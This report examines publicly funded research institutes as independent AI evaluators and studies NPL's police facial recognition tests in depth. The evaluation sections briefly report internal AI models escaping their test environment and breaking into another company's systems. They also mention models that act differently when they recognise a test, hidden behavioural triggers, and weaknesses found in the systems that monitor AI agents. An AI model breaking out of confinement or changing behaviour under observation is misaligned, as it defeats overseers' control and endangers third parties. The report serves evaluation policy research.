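# Publicly Funded Applied Research Institutes as Independent Evaluators of AI

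## What these institutes are and what evaluating AI requires

Applied research institutes are state-backed bodies, neither universities nor companies, that do practical research and testing, often partly for paying clients. Examples are Fraunhofer in Germany, TNO in the Netherlands, LNE in France and ETRI in South Korea. National measurement institutes, the public laboratories that keep a country's measurement standards, also roughly fit this description. They include the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States. Institutes of these kinds have long tested things like building materials, voting machines and car exhausts, and several now test AI.

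Evaluating AI means empirically testing a model or system for performance, capabilities, risks or bias. The companies that build the leading models hold the data, logs and model access needed for this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that these companies therefore largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists only a small number of specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies, and describes the evaluators as dependent on company goodwill. An established public laboratory is an obvious candidate to join them because it has its own staff and budget, but its industrial clients or the ministry above it may have a stake in the results.

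### The institutes and their neighbours

Policy documents usually call the institutes research and technology organisations (RTOs). *The contribution of RTOs to socio-economic recovery, resilience and transitions* (Larrue and Strauka, 2022) describes them as non-profits that combine knowledge, skills and facilities to do research and development with public and industrial partners. The OECD produced the study, but the institutes' European association, EARTO, paid for it. Some institutes are networks of fairly autonomous centres, like Poland's 32-member Łukasiewicz network. Others serve a single industry or build on a single technology, and a few, such as RISE in Sweden, have grown or merged into one large organisation. This structure matters for testing because, in a loose network, one centre could examine a company's product while another centre under the same name helps that company develop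 the next one.

The institutes' origins also differ. The consultancy Technopolis traces some to industry research associations, some to government efforts to promote industrial development, and others to testing and technical services. Testing is therefore the original work of some institutes but a secondary activity at others. Nearly all of them help business. In the survey by Larrue and Strauka, the institutes ranked economic impact first among their objectives and influence on policy last. An evaluator has to be willing to give companies unwelcome findings, which is not the work most of these institutes have traditionally done.

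Universities, regulators and private certifiers do related work. EURAB (2005), then the EU's research advisory board, used EARTO's definition to distinguish organisations by their main activity: universities educate, enterprises make and sell things, and the institutes provide research and technical services to others. A regulator has legal powers, such as the power to demand documents or keep a product off the market, whereas an institute normally reports its results and leaves the decision to someone else. A private certifier sells certification, a formal statement that a product or process meets stated requirements. Some applied institutes also sell certification, so they differ from private certifiers mostly in who owns them and whether they receive any public money.

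Two newer kinds of body work only on AI. The first is the non-profit evaluator. METR, the best known, studies the most advanced AI agents to see whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. These non-profits specialise in the models at issue, but they depend on donors for money and on developers for access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of them grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic AI risk, and that staff move between them and the AI companies.

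Governments have meanwhile set up their own AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) lists ten members, including Kenya and the European Union. Some belong to the older laboratories. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, and South Korea's is part of ETRI.

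### Three sources of income

An applied research institute typically combines base funding, public project grants won in competition, and contract research. Base funding is public money that it receives without having to win a particular contract. Contract research is work that a company or ministry commissions and pays for. EARTO describes a model in which each source provides about a third of income, but few institutes match it. Across the 131 organisations that Larrue and Strauka examined, base funding made up about 43 per cent of income in 2019–20, competitive public money 28 per cent and private commissions 23 per cent. The very large institutes raise the overall share of base funding and lower that of private commissions. Base funding came to 45 per cent of income at the very large institutes and 18 per cent at the very small, and about half the organisations got less than a fifth of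 their income from it.

Base funding probably gives a tester the most independence, since no client can withdraw it after a bad result. Governments can still reduce it. At the French energy institute IFP Energies nouvelles, the state allocation fell from 53 per cent of income in 2010 to 44 per cent in 2019. According to a study from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, institutes typically use base funding to build a capability, which they extend in early-stage work with industry and sell as a service once the technology matures. Such funding would also let a laboratory learn to test AI agents early, before it has a paying customer.

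A project grant pays for the work described in the funding call and ends on a fixed date. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) draws on twelve African evaluation projects to argue that such grants can support a good single evaluation but are poorly suited to keeping a team and its computers in place through repeated model updates. The sample is small and regional, but the point about end dates applies to project grants anywhere.

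Under an industry contract, the client may choose the question, control the report and take the next job elsewhere, so the tester may be lenient without being told to be. Adan and colleagues cite Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on industry feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could cost them future access. The average private commission in the OECD sample was worth €143,000, which is little to a large institute, but a long run of commissions from the same client would matter more. Contract work with many users also keeps researchers' skills current, and a tester who has never seen how industry uses a technology may test the wrong thing.

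### How an evaluation proceeds

A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot or agent, is an AI model that can be used for many tasks. Suppose the worry is that such a model could help an inexperienced person break into a company's computers. The tester first turns this worry into a path to harm by specifying who the attacker is, what that person cannot do alone, and which step the model might supply. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute was renamed in February 2025, sets the goal of defining beforehand which results would count as crossing a danger threshold. The choice of path matters because a weak result in one area of hacking proves little about the others. The institute found that models' performance varied greatly between areas.

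The next step is to choose the tasks, the simplest of which are sets of questions. For agents, the institute often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a hidden item in a target computer system. Experts can also probe the model by hand, or the institute can run a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Automated tasks can test many things quickly but do not mirror real use. Uplift studies come closer to real use but are too slow and demanding to run for every risk.

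Then the tester runs the model. It may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester asked badly. Evaluators therefore try different prompts, give the model software tools, train it further on the subject or break its safeguards, a process called elicitation. They will overestimate the model if they refine these methods on the same tasks they later score, so the AI Security Institute uses separate tasks for each. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, may also behave differently during one.

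Either human experts or a second language model can do the scoring. The model follows written marking rules, and the testers check its marks against the experts'. To interpret the scores, the institute compares them with those of people or other models, and asks whether the task is a fair stand-in for a harm that nobody can safely test. Publication is the last step, and participants in a discussion recorded by the AI Security Institute noted a tension between openness about methods and the danger of helping others reproduce a worrying capability.

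Testers may not have time for all this. The institute expected a light, automated round to take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and the deepest testing to take several weeks. Because a model may be released soon, the institute writes and reviews its methods and a draft report before it gets the model.

When a laboratory tests to a written standard, a committee has already set the method and often the pass mark. A laboratory testing a general-purpose model has to decide much of both itself, and a client, a developer or a minister could try to influence the result through each choice. This lack of settled methods and pass marks is also why the AI Security Institute judged the science too immature for evaluations to serve as certification. The institute's own results describe one system at one time and do not establish that the system is safe.

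### What access lets a tester conclude

Black-box access means that the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The tester can show that a harmful behaviour can occur by finding one clear example, but has little basis for concluding that a behaviour cannot occur, having tried perhaps a few thousand of a practically endless number of inputs. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope.

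Deeper access comes in degrees. With what Tlaie and Farrell call grey-box access, the tester sees some of the model's internals, such as the activity of its artificial neurons or the probabilities behind each word. The tester can then look for hidden triggers that set off unexpected behaviour, or check whether the model leaks its training data. "De facto white-box" access lets the tester run any procedure on the model without copying it, and white-box access is unrestricted. These methods can reveal a capability that no prompt happened to bring out. They do not give certainty because, as Tlaie and Farrell concede, even developers have limited insight into how their models work.

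Some of the most useful access does not involve inspecting the model's internals. The AI Security Institute asks for a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to switch safeguards off. This lets testers tell whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or only refuses to do it. The institute also asks to talk with the company's own testers and see their results.

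An evaluator can also work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside tests still run through an external interface, but that METR placed one person at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 and found several previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Prompting from outside would not have revealed them. In July and August, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. Even on the premises, the investigators could not query the model involved, which was the access that mattered most.

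The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft EU rules that would let the European Commission demand a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the same access as the developer's own staff. A research institute acting alone could not use these powers, because they would belong to the Commission.

### From AEF-1 to five questions

The nearest thing to a common standard for outside evaluators is AEF-1, which Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025; Transluce, itself a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. As Adan and colleagues describe it, the standard sets four conditions for an independent evaluation:

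- sufficient access, at the least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model and ideally a view of its internals
- sufficient resources, meaning time and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests
- analytic autonomy, so that the evaluators settle the scope, the methods and the presentation of results
- transparency about method

These conditions cover one evaluation at a time and assume that the evaluator already has access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 also fails to cover recent employment at a developer and pending job offers, allows donors to keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and does not address the evaluator's hope of being invited back. He openly opposes the forum, but his last objection is hard to dismiss, and it applies as much to a public laboratory with repeat customers as to a non-profit.

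The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets stricter financial conditions for evaluators who work inside companies. It says they should keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Many non-profits could easily meet the last condition, but an applied research institute with a large contract from the same developer could not.

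An evaluator's independence also depends on its relationship with the government, which standards aimed at developers tend to leave in the background. An evaluator can be independent of the developer but not of the government, or the reverse. Adan and colleagues define an independent evaluation as one in which the evaluators use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever provides the infrastructure for the tests. For a state-backed institute, that provider is often the government, which may want a particular result because it wishes to promote a national industry or has already decided to buy the system under test. NIST states that CAISI's work in the international network aims to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Closeness to the state also has advantages, including access to secret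 knowledge about weapons and attackers.

Five questions follow, and they apply to a wall panel or a diesel car as well as to a language model.

1. Who pays? AEF-1 asks for enough resources; where they come from, and who could withdraw them, matters as much.
2. What access do the testers get, and can anyone take it away?
3. What are they competent to test? Time and computing power are of little use to staff who do not know the technology. In older fields accreditation, a formal check that a testing body is competent and impartial, helps to answer this. For AI, Kalkar and colleagues describe the accrediting bodies as still nascent.
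4. Who decides on publication? Autonomy over the presentation of results means little if the commissioner, the party that ordered and paid for the evaluation, can keep the report in a drawer.
5. Must anyone act on the result? None of AEF-1's four conditions covers this, and the law is only beginning to. Kalkar and colleagues note that a California law of September 2026 creates an official status for independent evaluators without obliging any developer to use one, while Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028. Even a duty to undergo an audit is weaker than a duty to fix what it finds.

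## Police facial recognition tests at Britain's National Physical Laboratory

Since 2022, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute in Teddington near London, has tested how well police software recognises faces. It is a public corporation owned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The contractor Serco ran the laboratory until the end of 2014, when the government took over the operating company. The department provides base funding for the core measurement work, and NPL earns the rest of its income from research grants and services to companies and public bodies.

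NPL does the face recognition tests under contract for police bodies and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, which also buys the software for the national police database. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* calls NPL "an independent and impartial organisation". That is a fair description of its position relative to the software companies, since none of them commissioned the tests. NPL has closer ties to the Home Office, which neither owns it nor sets its base funding but belongs to the same government and repeatedly gives it more work.

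The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) first tested software from the Japanese company NEC. The Metropolitan Police had won Home Office funding in August 2021 to test the accuracy of face recognition and its "equitability", meaning whether it treats demographic groups alike (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The force collected photographs and street video in 2022, and NPL has since tested other companies' products on the same material. Computer Weekly reported that, at the setting NPL highlighted, NEC's software would wrongly match about one passer-by in 6,000 against a list of 10,000 faces. At slightly looser settings, it produced more false matches for Black people than for Asian or white people. The two products NPL tested later showed a similar pattern.

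### The Police National Database test

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, an algorithm made by Cognitec compares it with these photographs. It scores each comparison for similarity and returns the highest-scoring faces as candidates, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer check by eye. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, and the ministry commissioned the test in winter 2023.

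The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The 401 volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and agreed to the use of their pictures. The dataset had 3,914 photographs of them, some in the style of custody photographs and others taken with phones and ordinary cameras, including selfies. To make a large database to search, NPL added about 180,000 "filler" images, real custody photographs of about 116,000 other people, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men.

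NPL then asked whether the software finds people who are in the database, and whether it "finds" people who are not. For the former it put one photograph of each volunteer in the database and searched with the other 3,513. For the latter it searched with all 3,914 photographs after taking out the volunteer's own picture, so that any match had to be wrong. Each set of searches gives a rate:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches with a true match in the database that return it.
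- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches without a true match that return somebody anyway.

When the software returned its best guess regardless of score, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But used this way, it will also name somebody when the right person is absent. A threshold reduces these errors by setting a minimum similarity score below which the software returns nobody. The table shows NPL's rates at five thresholds, with approximate counts calculated from those rates.

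| Threshold | True positive rate | True matches missed, of 3,513 | False positive rate | False positives, of 3,914 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 7 | 32.6% | 1,276 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 18 | 13.1% | 513 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 35 | 2.7% | 106 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 91 | 0.2% | 8 |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 285 | 0.0% | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 removes about 1,170 false positives and loses 28 true matches, which seems worthwhile. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 removes the last 106 false positives but loses another 250 true matches. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss a suspect and how bad it is to put an innocent person on a list of candidates, and no laboratory can measure that.

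NPL was well placed to test the software because it could run it, see the scores and vary the threshold. It didn't need to see the algorithm's internals to measure error rates, because it already knew the right answer to every search. It could also follow international standards for biometric testing. Testers of general-purpose models rarely have known answers or comparable standards to work with.

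The test was easier than police work in some ways. The photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police often start from CCTV images. The database was also about a hundred times smaller than the real one. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a later report on a different product, uses the rule that a small false positive rate grows in proportion to the number of faces in the database. So although the test produced no false positives at 0.9, a search of 19 million photographs still might.

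### How many errors the racial difference rests on

NPL compared the groups' false positive rates at a threshold of 0.8 because there were too few errors at 0.85 to tell the groups apart. It published rates by group but not counts, though readers can roughly estimate the counts from the average of 9.8 photographs per volunteer.

| Group | Volunteers | False positive rate at 0.8 | Estimated false positives |
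|---|---|---|---|
| White | 168 | 0.04% | 1 |
| Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 38 |
| Black | 111 | 5.5% | 60 |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 58 |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 2 |

The rate for white volunteers therefore seems to rest on a single false positive. The standard error, which measures how far a figure might be off by chance, also suggests this. If only one person in a group has any errors, the group's average error rate equals its standard error, and NPL gives 0.04 per cent for both. One false match among about fifteen photographs of one white volunteer would produce this figure. The breakdown by sex suggests that the volunteer was a woman.

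The most quoted result appears in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, which reported that at certain settings the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The rates were 9.9 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and the lower rate comes from one photograph. If that photograph had scored slightly lower, the ratio would have been infinite, and with two more false positives for white women it would have been nearer 30.

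The difference itself does not depend on that photograph. At a threshold of 0.75 there were many more errors, roughly 40 for white volunteers and 260 for Black volunteers, giving rates of 2.4 and 23.7 per cent. This tenfold difference is much better evidence than a hundredfold difference based on one error, because it is based on hundreds. Nearly all the errors for Black volunteers at 0.8 involved women, which the overall figure of 5.5 per cent does not show.

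A false match harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect and is usually of the same race and sex as the person in the search photograph. NPL therefore also estimated who the false candidates would be if the police searched for people in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37 per cent of the top false candidates when each group was searched for equally often, but 9 per cent when searches were in proportion to arrests. NPL concluded that the mix of people the police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of each group's share of the false candidates, but Black women made up only about 1 per cent of the arrests NPL used, so they were still about nine times as common among the false candidates as among those arrested. White men made up 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the false candidates.

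### What the police did with the result

Police chiefs knew of the bias long before the public did. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, they learned in September 2024 that an NPL review had found more wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for matches. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned possible matches had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but had hurt operations.

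The fall is hard to interpret. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 per cent of the true matches, whereas the number of police searches that returned possible matches fell by three quarters. Perhaps most of the lost candidates were the wrong people, and the higher threshold was correctly excluding them. Or perhaps police photographs are so much worse than the volunteers' that true matches also score low, and the police were losing real suspects. Someone would have had to follow up a sample of the lost candidates to find out. The forces complained about the number of leads, which is weak evidence of how many were right.

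The report became public on 4 December 2025, some fifteen months after the police chiefs received the finding. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only shortly before publication. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, responded that meaningful oversight requires "the timely publication of relevant research". Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences in performance between racial groups.

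The Home Office wrote in its summary that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances", and that it finds a true match in over 99 per cent of searches at the setting the police use. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists what that setting was. In NPL's table, however, a true positive rate that high occurs only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the racial differences were large.

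The ministry said it had acted on the report and bought a new algorithm that showed no significant demographic variation at suitable settings, which it planned to test in operation in early 2026. The police reissued their guidance on checking candidates by eye, and the ministry asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The law requires public bodies to have "due regard" to equality, but it sets no error rate at which a force must change its threshold or stop searching.

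Home Office funding does not seem to have made NPL more lenient, since NPL reported large racial differences in a system that its client had bought. But the finding stayed inside government for over a year, and the police, who had the most to lose from a higher threshold, were free to lower it again.

### Two tests of one live system

Live facial recognition cameras, usually on a police van, scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. An alert may lead an officer to stop someone within seconds, so a false match has more immediate consequences than in a database search. Essex Police has used a system with an algorithm from the Israeli company Corsight since August 2024, with the match threshold set at 55 on a scale of 100.

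The force had relied on NPL's work on a different product before anyone independently tested that setting. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch noticed that an earlier Essex assessment committed the force to a threshold of "0.6 or above", a figure from the NEC test. NPL warned in the Cognitec report that a threshold for one algorithm can't be applied to another.

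NPL published its own test of the Corsight product in March 2026. It ran the software on the 2022 video instead of testing it live on a street. In the video, the volunteers walked among the ordinary crowd past police cameras on Oxford Street and at Piccadilly Circus in London and on Queen Street in Cardiff, about ten times each. That gave the software 3,988 chances to recognise someone. At the threshold of 55, it found 89 per cent of the volunteers who were on the watchlist. When NPL took the volunteers off the watchlist, the software gave seven false alerts.

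The false alert rates that the police later quoted are based on those seven false alerts. NPL ran the test with a watchlist of 180,000 faces, far larger than any force uses. It then divided the resulting rate by ten to estimate one false alert per 5,700 people for a watchlist of 18,000, and by a hundred to estimate one per 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800. Three volunteers triggered the seven alerts, and the published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. NPL rightly called these numbers too small to show a difference between groups.

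NPL nevertheless judged the algorithm "equitable" at a threshold of 55, because its criteria count a difference against a system only if it is statistically significant. A test that produces few errors will rarely show a significant difference, so systems will tend to pass it whether or not they deserve to. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts and the difference was significant. NPL judged the system not equitable at that threshold with a watchlist of 18,000, because the estimated false alert rate for Black women exceeded the ceiling of one in 1,000 that police guidance suggests.

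Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the same company's system in the street. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past working police vans in Chelmsford (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). At the same threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update. It identified men more often than women, and Black people more often than others. The Cambridge study found the racial difference statistically significant, and the force's own *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) puts the gap between Black and white participants at about ten percentage points.

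False alerts were rare in Chelmsford too. The system misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. The Cambridge report called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If race made no difference, four or more of the six would be Black about 4 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but rests on very few people. Jennings, a detective superintendent, writes however that the study found no disparity in incorrect identification at a threshold of 55.

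### Why one test found 89 per cent and the other 51

Both figures are for a threshold of 55, so the threshold is not the obvious explanation. Changing it also had little effect in NPL's test, where lowering it to 45 raised the share of people found only to 94 per cent. But the same threshold can exclude many more true matches when the pictures are bad, because faces that are blurred, turned away or half hidden get lower scores.

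NPL's material was probably easier for the software. The watchlist photographs of the volunteers were taken on the same day as the video, so nobody had aged or grown a beard. All five days were bright and sunny, and the volunteers were told to walk through the cameras' view and not to look down at their phones. Even so, the share found varied from 84 per cent on one day at Oxford Street to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus, a significant difference and slightly larger than the one between demographic groups. The software could easily have done worse on a February day in Chelmsford, with different cameras and angles. The company may also have changed the software or its settings in between, in which case the tests covered only roughly the same product.

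Essex's records also suggest that faces score lower in the street. By February 2026 the force had scanned 2.59 million faces in 76 deployments and recorded four false alerts, according to Jennings. (The force's website gives 108,000 faces, which is too low, as one deployment alone scanned 39,401.) At NPL's estimated rate of one in 57,000, there would have been about 45 false alerts. Lower scores in the street would produce fewer false alerts as well as fewer correct ones. The difference may also be due to who was scanned, since NPL tested a deliberately mixed group of people, while most of Essex's population is white, and no white volunteer set off a false alert at 55.

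Only the Cambridge study found a significant racial difference, even though NPL's sample was larger, because the difference in NPL's test was smaller. The software NPL tested recognised 90.8 per cent of Black volunteers and 87.6 per cent of white ones. With 401 people, that gap of about three points could easily be chance, whereas a ten-point gap would have been hard to attribute to chance. Black volunteers also came in larger numbers on the day at Piccadilly Circus, when the software did best, which probably exaggerated the gap. Groups have less room to differ when a system recognises nearly everyone than when it recognises only half.

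NPL's reused video is good for comparing products because each one is tested on the same faces in the same light. The Cambridge study is the better guide to what happened around an Essex police van, though it covers one place and fewer people. NPL's 89 per cent does not measure performance in Essex, and a force that wants to know how its own system performs needs a test like the Cambridge one.

### The police reply

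Essex Police had both the NPL and Cambridge results by November 2025, four months before it published them. The *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) of ecda, an Essex public data partnership, record that the committee advised the force not to ignore either study and suggested bringing NPL and Cambridge together to work out why the studies differed. The force's published reply does not mention such a meeting. The force asked Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, to interpret the results.

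Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* states that neither study found that the algorithm falsely identifies people disproportionately. It adds that NPL found no significant bias at 55, and that the force's own records of past deployments show no disparity after an alert or arrest. This gives rather little weight to the Cambridge finding about the six misidentified people. The reply acknowledges that both studies found the system best at recognising Black men. But a low rate of false alerts does not address the concern Bland described to the journalists, that a Black offender walking past the cameras is more likely to be caught than a white one.

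The Cambridge report recommended a lower threshold. Taylor advised against going below 50 except in exceptional need, and saw little reason to go even to 51. He wrote that going to 51 would find 1.7 per cent more of the people sought but raise the proportion of false alarms by 0.23 per cent. These percentages are hard to compare, because the first applies to the few wanted people who pass a van and the second to everyone who passes. The 0.23 also appears to come from NPL's watchlist of 180,000, while Essex's lists average about 2,000. With a list of 2,000 and NPL's rates, a typical deployment of 34,000 faces would produce about one extra false alert, and the police would find one more wanted person in about every ten deployments. Those figures support Taylor's advice, but it is less clear that results from the street do, because there the system missed half its targets and gave far fewer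 false alerts than NPL's rates predict.

Accounts differ on why Essex stopped using the system on 26 August 2025. The force told reporters that it paused because of the potential bias in the Cambridge results. Jennings's assessment gives that reason too, but also cites three false alerts in nine days, at least one of them from a very poor watchlist picture. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that Corsight's announcement connected the pause to an ICO audit. By pausing and having the supplier work on the disparity and change the software to reject small pictures, Essex went further than the police chiefs had over the national database.

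Deployments resumed in April 2026. The company reported that in the first 22, the cameras scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, which led to 57 arrests and included no false matches. This is reassuring about innocent passers-by, but nobody knows how many wanted people the cameras missed, or whether those people were more often white. Measuring that requires a test with actors on a known watchlist, as in Chelmsford.

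Under Essex Police's April 2026 procedure (Essex Police, 2026), the threshold will ordinarily be at or above the level at which testers detect no bias, but an officer can lower it with a written reason. NPL's findings therefore have some practical effect in Essex, but the rule has the same weakness as NPL's criterion, which is that smaller tests detect less bias.

### Open testing in the United States

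NIST, the American measurement institute, has long tested face recognition differently. Developers anywhere can submit their algorithms for free. NIST runs them on its own computers, using large collections of government photographs that the developers never see, and publishes the results under each developer's name. No police force or ministry has to commission a test of a particular product, and none can withhold an inconvenient result.

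NIST also tests on a larger scale. For a 2019 report on demographic effects, NIST's Patrick Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. The size of the gap varied greatly between algorithms, however, and a few showed no detectable gap when searching a database. A buyer can learn from this that bias depends partly on the product chosen. NPL's test of Cognitec alone could not show that, although NPL has used the same photographs to test several products, which allows some comparison. Policing Insight reports that in NIST's more recent rankings, the 16 leading algorithms all miss fewer than 1 per cent of people when false positives are held at 0.3 per cent.

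NIST's results also have limits as a guide to police use. Developers choose what to submit and may sell a different version. A ranking based on still photographs provides little evidence of how well an algorithm will work with a camera on a van in the rain, so something like the Cambridge test is still necessary. Police forces can also buy an algorithm that ranked badly.

Publication makes suppliers' claims easier to check. Essex Police chose its system partly on the basis of Corsight's account of NIST tests from 2022. According to Jennings, the company claimed in that account to have the lowest "bias differential" of any algorithm. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST's public data contained nothing to support the company's accuracy figures or its claim to be the least biased. Big Brother Watch accused the force of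 taking the company's claims at face value. Even on the figures in the assessment, the algorithm wrongly matched Black women more than twice as often as white women. The "differential" of 0.0006 is the gap between a false match rate of 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for white women.

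## AI assessment as a service in Germany, France and the Netherlands

Fraunhofer in Germany, LNE in France and TNO in the Netherlands also test AI systems, but as part of a broader service. A client can ask the same institute for help with designing a system, choosing its data, training staff and preparing documents for a regulator. This is convenient for the client, but the institute may end up judging work it helped produce. Most of the systems the institutes describe testing do one job, such as transcribing speech or flagging possible welfare fraud.

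### How Fraunhofer earns its money

Fraunhofer has more than 30,000 employees at 74 institutes and independent research units. Base funding from the German federal and state governments may cover no more than a third of its "contract research" budget, and the institutes must win the rest from companies and public funding programmes. Fraunhofer uses the term unusually broadly, to include base funding and public grants as well as work that clients commission. The 2025 amounts below come from Fraunhofer's *Finances*, except for base funding, which is the total minus the other amounts.

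| Source | € million | Share of €3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with industry | 768 | 24% |
| Licence fees from industry | 198 | 6% |
| Publicly funded projects | 1,254 | 39% |
| Base funding | about 980 | 31% |

Industry provided €966 million, or 30 per cent of Fraunhofer's budget. Fraunhofer reports 31.0 per cent because it divides by a slightly different budget. The 24 per cent from contracts is a better guide to how much Fraunhofer depends on satisfying clients, because licence fees pay for the use of existing inventions. That share is close to the 23 per cent average for private commissions in Larrue and Strauka's sample of institutes. Fraunhofer differs more from the sample in its base funding, which is 31 per cent of its budget compared with 43 per cent in the sample.

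The incentives inside each institute probably matter more to an evaluation than these totals. Fraunhofer treats a high share of outside revenue as one measure of an institute's success, and says the pressure to find contracts encourages entrepreneurial thinking. This makes sense for an organisation whose main job is to get research into industry, but it is awkward for an evaluator, because a team that fails a client's system may lose follow-on work that would have counted in its favour. One large client could matter a great deal to a testing team within an institute, even though no single company can matter much to Fraunhofer as a whole. Fraunhofer earns nearly a billion euros from industry, which comes to about €13 million per institute if divided evenly.

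### The Fraunhofer catalogue applied to bank loans

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out how to assess an AI application. Fraunhofer IAIS, an institute near Bonn, first published the guideline, usually called the AI Assessment Catalog, in German in 2021. It runs to more than 160 pages and is meant for both developers and outside assessors.

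Suppose a bank wants an assessment of a program that decides on loan applications. The bank first writes a short profile of the program, covering its task, its inputs and outputs, who supervises it and which uses it is unsuitable for. The assessment covers the whole application in its intended use, including the ordinary software that checks the model's outputs or passes them on. A model that is accurate in the laboratory could still fail if this software mishandles the results.

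Next comes a rating of low, medium or high for each of six dimensions, according to how much damage a failure could do:

- fairness
- autonomy and control
- transparency
- reliability
- safety and security
- data protection

Automated lending is one of the catalogue's examples of a high rating for fairness, because it controls access to an essential service. The assessor can skip any dimension with a low rating, but reliability can never be rated low, since an application whose mistakes did not matter might as well produce random answers. These ratings already require judgement, and a developer who wanted an easy assessment would try to keep them low.

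For each remaining dimension, the bank or the assessor identifies specific risks and sets objectives for reducing them. Fairness has two risk areas. The program may learn to discriminate during development, for instance from old lending decisions, or it may become unfair later as conditions or its users' behaviour change. The catalogue lists the grounds of discrimination in German equal treatment law, such as ethnic origin, sex, age and disability, but the bank should also consider other groups that its program might harm.

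The objectives then need criteria, with numbers if possible. Poretschkin and colleagues give no general pass marks, because a threshold that suits one application could be too lax or too strict for another. The bank has to choose a measure and a target range and justify both. For fairness between groups, it could require equal approval rates or equally accurate predictions. Suppose 80 of every 100 men who apply would repay their loans, and 70 of every 100 women. A program that predicted this perfectly would be equally accurate for both sexes but would approve a larger share of men, so whether it passed would depend on which measure the bank had chosen.

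Evidence that the program meets the criteria comes from measures applied to the data, the AI component, the software around it and its later operation. The bank might document that its training data represents women adequately, provide a test report with error rates by group, and describe how staff will notice if the program becomes less fair over time.

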